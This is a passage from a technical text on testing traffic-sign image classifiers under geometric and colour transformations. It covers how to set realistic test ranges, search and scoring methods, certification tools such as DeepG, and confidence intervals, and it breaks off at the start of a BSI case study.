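The effect of mirroring depends on the class. A "give way" sign, which in Germany is a plain triangle, looks the same in a mirror and keeps its label. A mirrored "keep right" sign is a "keep left" sign, so the tester can use the copy only after swapping the label. A mirrored stop sign has backwards letters and matches no real sign, so the tester should leave it out.

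Large rotations cause the same problem. The arrow on a "keep right" sign points diagonally down to the right. If the sign is turned 45 degrees clockwise, the arrow points straight down and means nothing, and at 90 degrees it points down to the left, which means "keep left".

A hue shift of 120 degrees changes a red traffic light to green, which makes the old label wrong. The same shift gives a speed limit sign a green border. A person might still guess "speed limit", but the red border is part of what defines the class, so a wrong answer from the classifier is only weak evidence of a fault.

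A shift can push part of the object out of the frame. A GTSRB crop 32 pixels wide has a margin of roughly 3 pixels around the sign, so a larger shift cuts off part of the sign. Losing a strip of the sign's border does little harm, but a speed limit sign that has lost its first digit shows only a zero and could be a 30, 50, 70 or 80 sign.

When the model under test is a detector or a segmentation model, the tester has to transform the correct answer along with the image. Suppose a round sign fills a box 60 pixels wide and high. Turning the image by 15 degrees turns the box too, and the smallest upright box around its four turned corners measures about 73 pixels each way, although the sign is still 60 pixels wide. A detector that draws a perfect box around the sign therefore gets an overlap score (shared area divided by combined area) of only 67%, which passes the common 50% rule but fails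 stricter ones. Testers can avoid this error with Tabernik and Skočaj's DFG data set, which marks its 13,239 signs from Slovenian roads with tight polygons instead of boxes, by turning each polygon and drawing a new box around the result.

The tester warps a pixel mask with the same matrix as the image, using nearest-neighbour interpolation. Bilinear interpolation would average the class numbers, so a pixel between class 2 and class 4 could come out as class 3, which may be a different kind of object. The score has to exclude pixels with no source in the original. Lambertenghi and colleagues considered it infeasible to distort the masks accurately enough, but this seems too pessimistic for small shifts and rotations.

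A transformed image can keep its correct label and still be an unfair test. An upside-down stop sign still means "stop", but a classifier that fails on it may never fail on the road. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) call such images invalid and note that they produce errors that would never occur in use and take up testing time that could be spent finding real faults.

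Invalid images tend to be more common among a model's failures than in the test set as a whole. *DILLEMA* (2025), a method that alters test images with generative models, had people check 300 random altered images, and all but one had kept their label. Among the images that the classifier got wrong, people accepted only 82.7%, so about one apparent failure in six may have been due to an invalid image rather than a classifier error. Rotations go wrong in fewer ways than generative models do, but the same selection effect applies. A random check can find almost no invalid images even when many of the failures are invalid, so the tester should check the failures as well. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also lets its human judges answer "unsure" and counts those answers separately. This option is sensible for road signs because a dim "30" may look like an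 "80" without clearly having become one.

### Asking people what they can still recognise

One way to set a limit is to find out how much an image can be changed before people start making mistakes. Hu, Salay and colleagues did this in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), with about 2,000 participants and eight transformations: brightness, contrast, changes to the red, green and blue channels, colour jitter, frost, defocus blur, JPEG compression and added noise.

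They did not set limits on the parameters themselves, because the same setting affects different images differently. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one can wash it out. They measured the visual change between the original and the altered copy instead:

$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image} \\ 1 - \text{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

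VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an image-quality metric that estimates how much of the original's visual information remains in the copy. It equals 1 when nothing is lost, so $\Delta_v$ ranges from 0 (no visible damage) to 1 (total loss). A second metric identifies the changes that people cannot see.

Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and had to say whether it contained a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each transformation, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images. Hu and colleagues sorted the results by level of visual change and looked for the lowest level at which people did significantly worse than on the originals.

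That level becomes the limit in two requirements for a model. Correctness-preservation requires the model to be at least as accurate on images altered within the limit $t_c$ as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the model to keep its original predictions, right or wrong, as often across all changes up to a limit $t_p$ as it does for the slightest changes. A tester can check this second requirement on road footage without labels.

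These are the limits for the colour changes and frost, on ImageNet photographs and on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images:

| Transformation | ImageNet $t_c$ | ImageNet $t_p$ | CIFAR-10 $t_c$ | CIFAR-10 $t_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |
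| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The numbers are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's running text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead of 0.87 for both. The contrast limits are also odd, because people began to change their answers long before their accuracy fell on ImageNet, while on CIFAR-10 their accuracy fell first.

Hu and colleagues then tested 13 models, and none satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. The requirements allow no drop at all, so a model can fail them with only a small loss. Under brightness changes, for example, ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, went from 99.56% to 99.17%. The largest losses were more serious, with one CIFAR-10 model falling from 99.36% to 91.33% under contrast changes. Several ImageNet models did slightly better than required on prediction-preservation, but not by enough to reach 95%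 confidence.

Someone testing a traffic sign classifier can reuse the method of Hu and colleagues but should not copy their limits. When they recomputed their results from random subsets of the images, the curves barely changed, so the limits hold for other photographs of the same kind. But the limits differ between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so they do not carry over from one data set to another. Deciding whether a picture contains a car is also much easier than telling 43 kinds of sign apart, so the limits for signs are probably lower.

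### Why the same measure fails for rotation

VIF compares the two images at each location. It works for changes that weaken the image or add noise without moving its content, which includes changes to brightness, contrast and colour. Rotation keeps the content intact but moves it, so edges in the original no longer line up with the same edges in the copy. VIF counts this as lost information even if a driver could still read the sign.

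Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, measured the mismatch for six other metrics. People first noticed that a photograph was rotated at about 3.6 degrees. On ImageNet photographs, the metrics reached the equivalent level of difference at 0.1 to 0.2 degrees. VIF, which they did not test, has the same weakness in principle. The 3.6-degree threshold is also unsuitable as a limit for a check, because people can still recognise a sign at rotations much larger than the one at which they first notice it is crooked.

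Several of the researchers behind the 2022 car experiment by Hu and colleagues later dropped the single cut-off. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 7,718 people and 21 models on 14 alterations, including brightness, colour jitter and changes of hue and saturation. They estimated accuracy at every level of visual change and took the area under the curve:

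$$R_a = \int_0^1 s_a(v)\,dv$$

where $s_a(v)$ is the accuracy at visual change $v$. No model matched people's accuracy over the whole scale, though a few of the best did better than people on some very badly damaged images. The paper says plainly that the measure does not cover geometric changes.

Averaging over the whole scale works for comparing a model with people, because both are tested on the same unreadable images. It is less suitable for deciding whether a classifier passes, because part of the score comes from images nobody could be expected to read.

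For rotation, the tester can skip the image metric and measure human performance at different angles. People can read a speed limit sign rotated by 40 degrees or more, so human performance mainly gives an outer limit, and the tester needs another reason to choose a smaller one.

### Measuring what the camera sees

Photographs from the road can justify the choice of test range. Tabernik and Skočaj developed a procedure for making realistic training images that also works for this purpose. They drew a flat template for most sign classes and computed the homography that maps each photographed sign onto its template. From this they estimated how far the sign was turned about each of three axes. They also recorded each sign's size and average brightness. They then fitted bell curves to the rotations, sizes and brightness values, using two overlapping curves for size.

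The angle of turn about the line of sight sets the range for ordinary rotation, and the other two angles set the range for unequal scaling, shear or a homography.

Measuring angles in the image also saves the tester from adding up separate causes of tilt. A road that slopes 2.5% sideways for drainage tips the car by 1.4 degrees. The car also leans in bends, signposts lean, and the bracket may hold the camera slightly crooked. The measured angle already includes all of these. Footage from a single car doesn't show how camera mounting varies between cars, so a manufacturer would have to measure several cars or add the tolerance of the bracket.

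Small signs make the measured spread too wide. On a sign 30 pixels across, the smallest size that Tabernik and Skočaj used, placing one corner a pixel too high tilts the estimated edge by about 2 degrees. Large, sharp images give better estimates.

Brightness needs separate treatment for each class because a white direction sign is brighter than a grey one in the same light. Tabernik and Skočaj therefore used a separate average brightness for each class and a common spread. A single setting that suits most signs could wash out the white ones.

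For training, they doubled the variance of the curves, which makes the typical deviation about 1.4 times as large as on the road. That is reasonable when preparing a model for rare cases. In a test, however, a tester who used the same widening would count failures on signs more extreme than those observed, so the tester should start from the measured spread and justify anything beyond it.

A range measured from photographs covers only the conditions in which they were taken. The DFG pictures come from daytime drives without rain, falling snow or fog, so their brightness distribution cannot justify a claim about night driving. *TestifAI* (2026) darkens GTSRB images to simulate night or shadow and changes the exposure to simulate overexposure. Naming a condition does not establish a realistic range for it, and only photographs taken at night can show how dark or bright a sign looks then.

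A tester can also set limits on the finished image instead of on the transformation setting. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) does this for an aerial surveillance detector by specifying limits on object size and mean image brightness. Both can be checked on any image, real or altered.

### Judging by eye

The easiest method is to increase a transformation's strength until the image becomes unreadable. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) set their limits this way, using their own judgement. In *PerturbationDrive*, which presents the newer version of their tool, Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) had three assessors work independently and then agree on the point at which a person could no longer tell how to drive. They set the maximum just below that point and divided the range into five equal steps.

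Using three assessors is better than using one, but adding more would not remove a bias in the procedure. Someone who watches a picture gradually darken already knows what is in it and will probably keep "seeing" the sign after a newcomer no longer can. Hu and colleagues avoided this by showing each photograph to a participant only once and briefly.

The method also cannot show how much images vary on the road, only the point at which they stop being readable. These two limits may be close together for brightness, but they are far apart for rotation. A range of test rotations based on readability alone would include signs lying on their sides.

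### Ranges picked to suit the result

A developer who knows that a classifier fails on images rotated by more than 12 degrees can test only up to 10 degrees and report a pass, while a critic can test up to 30 and report a failure. The choice of range can also reverse a comparison between models. ImageNet-C contains almost no images with slight noise, and Shen and colleagues found two models whose ranking under noise changed when they measured the full range of noise levels. Hu and colleagues found that, compared with what people tolerate, ImageNet-C's brightness range is too wide and its ranges for frost, blur and noise are too narrow.

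Human experiments leave the least room to manipulate the range, but they still leave some. The designer chooses the task, the viewing time and the number of participants. A small study is less likely to detect a real drop in human accuracy, so it tends to produce a wider range and a harder test for the model. Road measurements depend on where and when somebody drove. Footage from sunny motorways would give a narrow range that makes the model look better than it is. The tester also has to decide whether the range should include 95% or 99.9% of what the camera recorded. Limits judged by eye are the easiest to manipulate because nobody else can recompute them, and they probably tend to make the range too wide.

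With all three methods, it helps to set the range and give reasons for it before running the model, and to publish accuracy at each strength as well as the overall result. A reader who thinks 10 degrees is too lenient can then look up the result at 15, provided the tester measured that far. *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion* (2024) treats accuracy as a function of distortion strength between stated lower and upper bounds, and calls the model reliable wherever accuracy stays above a chosen threshold.

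### A range for rotation and one for brightness

Suppose a manufacturer wants to check a classifier for the 43 GTSRB classes that will be used in daylight. The measurements below are invented, but the steps would be the same with real ones.

For rotation, the "keep right" sign sets an outer limit well below 45 degrees. The manufacturer then photographs 1,000 different signs from several cars and finds that all of them are within 10 degrees of upright. When none of $n$ independent cases shows an event, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so at most about 0.3% of signs on similar roads lean more than 10 degrees. This justifies a range from -10 to +10 degrees without assuming a bell curve, which would probably underestimate the number of badly bent posts. The 15 degrees assumed earlier would be too wide for the pass mark here, but is worth testing and reporting separately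 because some signs do get knocked askew.

For brightness, the manufacturer computes the mean stored value of each sign crop. Among the stop signs, 98% lie between 50 and 190 on the 8-bit scale, with 1% darker and 1% brighter. The range applies to the altered image, so the permitted gain depends on the original:

| Mean of the original | Gain that reaches 50 | Gain that reaches 190 | Result of a fixed range from 0.5 to 1.5 |
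|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.83 | 3.17 | 30 to 90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 50 to 150 |
| 160 | 0.31 | 1.19 | 80 to 240 |

The fixed range suits two of the three images poorly. It makes the dark one darker than almost any real stop sign and never bright enough to represent bright light, and it brightens the pale one far past the upper limit. The calculation also ignores clipping, which lowers the mean when bright pixels are capped at 255, so the software should measure the mean of each finished copy instead of relying on the multiplication.

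Combining the two ranges creates images rarer than those at either limit alone. If 1% of signs are darker than 50, at most 0.3% lean more than 10 degrees, and the two are unrelated, then no more than about 3 signs in 100,000 do both. People may also be unable to read such a sign even if they could cope with the darkness or the tilt alone. The manufacturer therefore shows people 300 copies from the extreme corners of the combined range, briefly and one at a time, with all 43 labels and "unsure" as possible answers. If they name every sign correctly, the share of broken labels at the corners is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If they mix up dark "30" and "80" signs, the manufacturer raises the lower brightness limit for those classes before looking at the classifier's answers.

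## Searching the range and scoring the result

After setting the range, the tester has to choose which transformations in it to try and how to combine thousands of right and wrong answers into one score. Either choice can change the score by tens of percentage points.

### Two scores and their denominators

Suppose the test set has $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Write $f$ for the classifier, $T_\theta$ for the transformation with settings $\theta$ (an angle and a shift, for example) and $\Theta$ for the range. Average-case accuracy is

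$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_{\theta \sim \Theta}\big[f(T_\theta(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Usually every setting in the range is equally likely to be drawn. A tester who has measured how often each angle occurs on the road can draw angles from that distribution instead.

For the robustness score, let $S$ be the set of transformations actually tested and $C$ the set of images that the classifier gets right before any alteration:

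$$R = \frac{\text{number of images in } C \text{ with } f(T_\theta(x_i)) = y_i \text{ for every } \theta \text{ in } S}{\text{number of images in } C}$$

Dividing the same count by all $n$ images instead gives the worst-case accuracy, which equals $R$ times the clean accuracy. For example, a model with a clean accuracy of 76% and a worst-case accuracy of 31% has a robustness score of 41%, so a report has to state which denominator it uses.

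Two papers report the same result as different percentages because they divide by different totals. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) used a sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images, of which a network classified 74 correctly. They proved for 65 images that no rotation of up to 10 degrees either way could change the network's answer. They report this as 87.8%, which is 65 out of 74. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, list it as 65.0%, which is 65 out of 100.

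Average-case accuracy and the robustness score can also differ widely, because an average doesn't show how the errors are spread over the images. Suppose 1,000 images are each tested with a grid of 775 transformations, and 1% of the 775,000 trials are wrong. If the 7,750 errors all fall on the same 10 images, the other 990 (99%) survive every trial. If the errors are spread evenly, each image has seven or eight, and none survives. If errors occurred at random, independently of each other, the expected share of survivors would be $0.99^{775}$, or about 0.04%.

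The denominator matters even in the 99% case. If the grid includes the unaltered image, the classifier already got the 10 bad images wrong before any transformation. The robustness score excludes those images, so it is 100%.

Adding transformations to $S$ can lower the robustness score but never raise it, so scores from a coarse grid and a fine grid are not comparable. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of average-case accuracy steadier without systematically lowering it.

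### Ways to search

Random draws are the simplest method, and they estimate average-case accuracy directly. They are less good at finding rare failures. If a fraction $p$ of the range fools the classifier on some image, then $k$ draws include at least one failure with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Ten random draws have an 89% chance of finding a failure that covers 20% of the range, but only a 10% chance of finding one that covers 1%. Raising the chance of finding the smaller failure to 95% takes about 300 draws.

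Worst-of-$k$ search draws $k$ transformations for each image and keeps the one on which the model does worst. With $k = 1$ it is an ordinary random test, and as $k$ grows it approaches an exhaustive search.

A grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced settings, so each new parameter multiplies the number of times the network must run. Five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles make 775 combinations, or 9.8 million runs for the 12,630 GTSRB test images. Adding five settings each for scale, shear and brightness would raise that to 1.2 billion.

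Gradient ascent searches for a failure without testing every combination of angle and shift. It tries to increase the loss, the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the search changes the angle and the shift in small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss fastest. This works in principle because bilinear interpolation makes the pixel values change gradually with the angle. Gradient ascent needs access to the inside of the network, while the other methods need only its outputs.

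Tian and colleagues guided their search in DeepTest by neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test images activate.

### Small rotations and shifts, searched thoroughly

Engstrom and colleagues compared these methods in a 2017 paper, revised in 2019. They used the limits given earlier, 30 degrees and about 10% of the image size, and the same grid of 775 combinations. They tested on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide. The gradient search took 200 steps from a random starting point.

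The table gives accuracy over all test images for networks trained in the standard way.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 draws | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| Grid, rotations only | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |
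| Full grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks have similar accuracy under random transformations, at 61% and 63%, but on the full grid their accuracy falls to 3% and 31%. Measuring only average-case accuracy would not reveal this difference.

Failures cluster on certain images. If every ImageNet photograph had the same 37% chance of failing at each draw, only 1% would pass all ten draws, but 48% did. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images failed at only a few grid points, while a sizeable minority failed at a fifth of them or more.

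Rotation and shift together cause more failures than either alone. On MNIST, at most 39% of the digits fail under a pure shift or a pure rotation, but 74% fail somewhere on the full grid. At least a third of the digits therefore fail only when both rotated and shifted, and testing the two transformations separately would miss them.

Gradient ascent did badly, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet 200 steps were no better than one random draw. To see why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for individual images. The plots had many low peaks, and a search that climbs one of them stops at the top, even if the classifier still gives the right answer there. MNIST had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the search has no slope to follow.

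This was a surprise because gradient methods work well in the better-known robustness test, which changes each pixel value by a tiny amount. That test can adjust thousands of values at once, while a search over one angle and two shifts can adjust only three, so it probably has fewer ways to escape a low local maximum.

The angles at which a classifier fails tend to form several separate intervals. A model can be wrong at 10 degrees, right at 14 and wrong again at 20. Testing only the two ends of the range can therefore miss failures, even though they look like the hardest cases.

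A classifier's resistance to one kind of alteration is poor evidence that it will resist another. A CIFAR-10 network trained against tiny pixel changes reached only 6% accuracy on the full grid, and the same training lowered an MNIST network's accuracy from 26% to 1%.

### What better training recovered

Engstrom and colleagues then tried three remedies. One was to augment the training data with random rotations and shifts, drawn either from the tested range or from a wider one of 40 degrees and about 13% of the image size.

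The second remedy, worst-of-10 training, includes the search in training. Each time the procedure uses an image, it draws ten transformations, runs the network on all ten transformed copies and trains only on the one with the highest loss. This makes training about six times slower.

The third was voting, a form of test-time augmentation that returns the most common answer across copies of the image instead of averaging their scores. Each copy was randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%.

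| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | ImageNet clean | ImageNet grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| Augmentation, tested range | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Augmentation, wider range | 88.83% | 61.69% | 66.19% | 33.86% |
| Worst-of-10, tested range | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 91.00% | 71.15% | 74.64% | 50.23% |
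| Worst-of-10, tested range, with voting | 93.38% | 77.33% | 74.92% | 56.45% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range, with voting | 93.40% | 81.52% | 73.38% | 56.23% |

Plain augmentation helped greatly on CIFAR-10, although the paper's introduction calls the gain there marginal. On MNIST it was nearly enough by itself, raising grid accuracy from 26% to 96%. On ImageNet it raised grid accuracy by less than 3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. The best ImageNet result was 56%, compared with 34% for augmentation alone, and it required both worst-of-10 training and voting.

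Average accuracy would have made augmentation look much more effective than worst-case accuracy did. The CIFAR-10 network trained with augmentation scored 91% on randomly transformed images, slightly more than on unaltered ones, but it still misclassified two in five images under at least one transformation on the grid.

Voting helps only when the network already classifies most altered copies correctly. Voting raised the standard CIFAR-10 network's grid accuracy from 3% to 8% but cut its clean accuracy from 93% to 80%, because it replaced easy upright images with altered copies that the network misclassified. It also lowered grid accuracy on the standard MNIST network.

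A cheaper refinement followed in 2019. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, used the same limits on CIFAR-10 and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss on the labelled image} + \lambda \cdot \text{distance between } f(x) \text{ and } f(x')$$

Here $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are the network's raw scores for the original and for an altered copy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network learns to give similar scores to both, as well as the right label. Adding the penalty removed about 20% of the errors that remained under the worst transformations, without extra computation. Training with the penalty on randomly drawn copies matched training without it on worst-case copies, using a fraction of the computation.

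### Newer architectures

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a search that concentrates on areas where failures seem likely. It minimises the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

The search treats the range as a box with one side per parameter and measures the margin at the centre. In each round, it picks boxes that either have a low margin or are still large enough to contain one, cuts them into thirds and measures the margin at the new centres. On ImageNet, with rotation, scaling and two shifts combined, the search and a grid search both reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 46%, while random draws reduced it to 49%. With rotation alone, all three methods gave 58%, so the smarter search only starts to help when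 several parameters vary together. The search took 4.5 seconds per image.

One test covered 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The search range allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to about 22 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. Accuracy fell substantially for every model. The best, a large transformer called BEiT, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%, and one of the standard vision transformers fell from 81.4% to 41.2%.

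Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger networks, especially deeper ones, are more robust. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers ended at 54.0%, 54.2% and 53.8%, although the largest has more than twice as many weights as the smallest. A vision transformer with more weights than any of them ended at 23.4%. Size seems to help within some model families, but it is a poor guide to robustness across families.

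Two papers from 2026 test more recent models under rotation, but neither searches a range, so their figures can't be compared with those from the 775-point grid. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, with a simple segmentation layer on top. The overlap score was 0.762 on unaltered images and 0.760 when the images were shifted with wrap-around, but 0.456 when they were turned by 90 degrees. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on tasks involving handwritten characters turned by 90 degrees. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, recognised no true matches, even with examples in the prompt. Examples led larger models to recognise more true matches but also to report false ones.

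Both results suggest that large modern models still have trouble with rotation. But a quarter turn is far outside any sensible range for road signs, and neither paper tested a sign classifier.

### Failures between the grid points

A grid search can only find failures at the points it tests. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid with angles 2 degrees apart and, on ImageNet, shifts 12 pixels apart. A classifier that fails only between 10.5 and 11.5 degrees would pass. Because any search can miss failures, it gives an upper limit on the share of images that are safe throughout the range. Certification gives a lower limit by proving for an image that no transformation in the continuous range changes the classifier's answer.

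A limit on how fast the classifier's margin can change with angle makes it possible to rule out errors between tested angles. The margin is positive when the classifier's answer is correct. Suppose it is 2 at an angle of 10 degrees and can never change by more than 1.5 per degree. Then it stays above zero for at least 1.3 degrees on either side, so the classifier gives no wrong answers in that stretch. With enough overlapping stretches, the whole range can be covered this way.

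The maximum rate of change is hard to determine, so GeoRobust estimates it from the steepest slope between points it has already tested. A steeper slope could exist in an untested part of the range. Its "verified" figures, such as 31% for the ResNet-50 that kept 54% under the search, are therefore estimates, not strict proofs.

DeepG, the system of Balunović and colleagues, obtains a real proof by a longer route. As the angle changes, each pixel of the rotated image traces a curve of brightness values. DeepG encloses that curve between two straight lines:

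1. It computes the pixel at a few sampled angles and fits a line that stays below all the samples but as close to them as possible.
2. It calculates how far the curve could dip below that line between the samples, using a guaranteed limit on how steep the curve can be.
3. It lowers the line by that amount. A second line above the curve comes from the same steps in reverse.

In the paper's example, a pixel in an MNIST digit has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best line below these samples is $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle. This line isn't below the pixel's value at every angle, because it gives 1.07 at an angle of 0 and no pixel exceeds 1. The largest amount by which it exceeds the pixel's value is 0.08, and the calculation has a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by the sum of these, 0.10, gives $0.97 -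 0.90\varphi$, which is below the pixel's value at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees.

A second program then carries these limits through the network layer by layer to calculate the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for each other label. If the correct label's lowest score is higher than every other label's highest score, the network's answer cannot change and the image is certified.

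The limits allow some combinations of pixel values that no rotation produces, so the proof can fail even when the classifier is safe, and a failed proof leaves the image undecided. Simpler limits, with one fixed minimum and maximum per pixel, are much looser because they don't account for how pixels change together. On CIFAR-10 with 10 degrees of rotation, the simpler limits certified 28.4% of the correctly classified images, compared with 87.8% for DeepG.

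Running a search and a proof on the same images gives upper and lower bounds on the robustness score. Of those 74 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, the network misclassified 8 under at least one of 100 random rotations per image, and DeepG certified 65 as robust. That left one image undecided, so the true score for that sample is between 87.8% and 89.2%.

Splitting the range into shorter pieces and certifying each one separately makes the limits tighter. On MNIST with 30 degrees of rotation, DeepG left 12 of 98 images undecided with 6-degree pieces. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, certified all 98 with 1-degree pieces, which showed that the network was also safe on the 12 undecided images.

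The randomised smoothing of Fischer and colleagues scales better, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to a modified classifier. That classifier runs the network many times for every image, up to 10,000 times according to Yang, Laurel and colleagues.

### Speed, scale and one driving result

Certification was slow at first. In 2019, certifying two large CIFAR-10 networks took an average of 528 and 1,652 seconds per image, for rotations of only 2 degrees. At the slower rate, certifying the GTSRB test set would take about eight months on one machine.

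Yang, Laurel and colleagues made the proof fast enough to use during training. They went back to a fixed minimum and maximum for each pixel, which they computed in parallel on a graphics processor, and split the range into very short pieces to compensate for the loose limits. Their training loss combines ordinary accuracy with the worst outcome the limits allow, which makes the network easier to certify. On CIFAR-10 with 10 degrees of rotation, the network reached 80.5% clean accuracy and 63.2% certified accuracy, measured on all 10,000 test images instead of 100.

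They also certified a steering model on a data set from Udacity, an online education company, to find how wrong its prediction could get if the frame was rotated by up to 2 degrees.

| Training | Mean error, unaltered | Certified mean error | Average width of the certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
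| Certified training | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, gave the most accurate network but hardly improved the proof. For both ordinary networks, the proof could rule out almost no steering angle between hard left and hard right. These networks might still steer steadily when the camera tilts, but the method could not prove it. Certified training reduced the uncertainty to about 5 degrees and was still more accurate than plain augmentation on unaltered frames.

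Super-DeepG (Cohen et al., 2026) keeps DeepG's sloping lines but finds them with direct formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It was developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, which want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Super-DeepG is up to 526 times faster than DeepG, partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. A CIFAR-10 image that took DeepG 40 minutes took Super-DeepG 2 to 8 seconds.

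Certified results are still modest in scale. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network with no special training. Yang, Laurel and colleagues used certified training and reached 13% to 17% for the same rotations, but their networks' clean accuracy was only 26% to 32%.

Certifying geometric and colour changes together is harder still. One of their CIFAR-10 tests allowed 1 degree of rotation, 1% scaling, a 1% contrast change and a brightness change of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 8-bit scale. They certified 42.3% of the images. The sign check assumed earlier covers a far wider range, with 10 degrees of rotation and gains that can halve or nearly double the brightness.

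A certificate also applies only to the transformation as programmed, including its interpolation and the black corners it leaves. It covers every computed rotation in the range but does not guarantee how the classifier will handle a photograph of a crooked sign.

### How precise is a score of 93%?

Suppose a classifier stays correct under every tested transformation for 93% of the 12,630 GTSRB test images. With a different sample of signs the figure would have come out slightly different. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ images is

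$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

which here gives 92.6% to 93.4%. The number of transformations does not appear in the formula. Testing 775 copies of each image makes the search more thorough, but the sample still contains 12,630 images and not 9.8 million.

The formula assumes that the images are independent, as is usual in machine learning. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains that knowing one example should reveal nothing about the others. GTSRB badly violates this assumption, because its 12,630 test images show only 421 signs, with 30 frames of each. Frames of the same sign share its tilt, dirt, background and usually its light. If the classifier fails on one frame, it will probably fail on the next, as with the overexposed yellow diamond from the 2011 competition.

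Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per sign, here 30, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a sign. It is 0 if the frames behave independently and 1 if all frames of a sign pass or fail together.

| $\rho$ | Equivalent number of independent images | 95% interval for a score of 93% |
|---|---|---|
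| 0 | 12,630 | 92.6% to 93.4% |
| 0.2 | 1,857 | 91.8% to 94.2% |
| 0.5 | 815 | 91.2% to 94.8% |
| 1 | 421 | 90.6% to 95.4% |

$\rho$ depends on the classifier and the transformations. The tester can avoid guessing it by resampling whole signs. The software draws 421 signs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, takes all 30 frames of each and recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives a 95% confidence interval. The tester must know which frames belong to which sign to use this method.

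When comparing two classifiers, the tester should compute the difference between their scores in each resample. Both classifiers are tested on the same hard signs, so much of the variation cancels out. Scores for single classes are much less certain than the overall score. The test set averages about ten physical signs for each of the 43 classes, so one bent or faded sign can change its class's score by ten points.

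Small samples limit the certification results in the same way. If 65 of 100 images are certified, the interval is roughly 56% to 74%, which is too wide to distinguish the result from the 63.2% that Yang, Laurel and colleagues measured on 10,000 images.

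## A worked case: checking a traffic sign classifier

In 2020, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) tested two traffic sign classifiers on transformed images, working with researchers from the Zurich company LatticeFlow. According to BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, this was the office's first study of how far testers can assess an AI system's reliability in different environmental conditions. Berghoff and colleagues published the main results in 2021, covering affine and colour transformations, alone and in pairs.

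### Two networks and their training

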